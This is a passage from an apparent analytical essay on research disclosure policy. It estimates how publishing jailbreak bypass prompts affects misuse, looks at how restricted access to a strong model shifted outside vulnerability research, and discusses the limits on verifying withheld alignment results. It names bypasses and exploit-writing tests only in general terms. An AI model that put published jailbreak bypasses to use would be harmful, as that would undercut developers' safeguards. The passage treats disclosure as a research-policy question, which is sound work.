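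A smaller study could count harmful requests before and after publication, as Mosk did with software flaws. For example, weekly requests using a bypass might rise from 10 to 40 after researchers publish the full prompts, while requests using similar bypasses rise from 10 to 25 after researchers publish only a general description. Publishing the prompts would then have added an estimated 15 requests a week, assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

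Either version should also record how soon developers blocked each bypass, because withholding details might reduce misuse but slow repairs. Neither could measure all misuse, because attackers can run open-weight models privately, where no developer sees their requests. The results would also apply only to less dangerous material, because no ethics board should approve a study that randomises whether to publish help with a biological weapon.

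### Deterred research and unequal access

It is also hard to measure how much the rules hinder research. Sri Ramulu and colleagues point out that a survey of published papers can't include research that people abandoned or never published for ethical reasons. They also cite earlier complaints that ethics review can be slow and expensive and delay research, though this may not be true of every board. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that company terms deterred researchers, but their evidence was mostly informal. These sources make it plausible that the rules deter research, but none shows how much useful work has been lost.

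Mosk reports on a related group, 7,237 outside researchers who look for flaws in other organisations' software. They had no access to Mythos Preview and suddenly had to compete with internal teams that did. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing organisations' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software, but about two and a half times as many in the software of other firms outside China. They were no less likely to report flaws in a given month than before.

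The 57% drop was small in absolute terms, about one fewer flaw every two years for researchers who had done most of their work on this software. Some of the decline may have started before the launch. Newcomers more than made up for it, and outsiders' reports to the Glasswing organisations roughly tripled overall.

Restricted access therefore seems to have redirected these researchers without making them quit, although Mosk did not measure their earnings. AI safety researchers may have less choice than people who hunt for software flaws, who can switch to another company's product, because finding out whether a particular restricted model is safe requires testing that model.

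Unequal access had a clearer effect on companies. Firms in China could not use Mythos Preview, and the Chinese models available to them were much weaker. In a US government test of exploit writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. The difference in disclosures suggests that the excluded firms left many flaws in their products that a stronger model might have found.

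This disadvantage partly falls on people who had no say in the decision, such as owners of routers made by an excluded firm. Many people in China also use software from Microsoft, Apple and other Glasswing members, so they share some of the benefit. Disclosures are an imperfect measure of that benefit, because a fix protects only those who install it.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

When researchers withhold material, readers have to take more on trust. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, for example, the researchers wrote the tests that graded attacks and repairs, but withheld the private test inputs and detailed scoring rules. Readers must also trust the researchers' assurance that no solution to the flaws was public when the AI systems attempted them. The team partly compensated by running a separate comparison on 209 already public flaws, where other teams should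 find the results easier to check. One system succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs in that comparison.

It is less clear how much withholding reduces checking across the field. The ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, none of which cited an independent check, give a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 27.8%. Zero cases in such a small sample still leave room for a substantial true rate. Under the method Navaie used, the upper limit when none of n papers qualifies is:

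3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

For ten papers, the limit is 27.8%. If Navaie's planned study of at least 30 papers also found none, the limit would fall to about 11%.

None of the ten papers in the pilot had been independently verified, which suggests that independent verification is uncommon in alignment research. The pilot does not show that secrecy is the reason. Only one paper met Navaie's standard for transparency, and because no papers were verified, the pilot can't show whether more open papers get checked more often.

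There are other plausible explanations. Navaie notes that AI researchers in general have little incentive to repeat or try to break one another's work, even when the code is public. A paper also can't cite a check that somebody carries out after it appears.

A better test would count the independent checks that each of a set of papers of similar age and subject received in the two years after publication. Researchers could then compare fully open papers, papers with controlled access, and papers with material withheld and no access offered. If papers with controlled access were checked about as often as fully open ones, researchers could withhold dangerous details from the public without greatly reducing verification.
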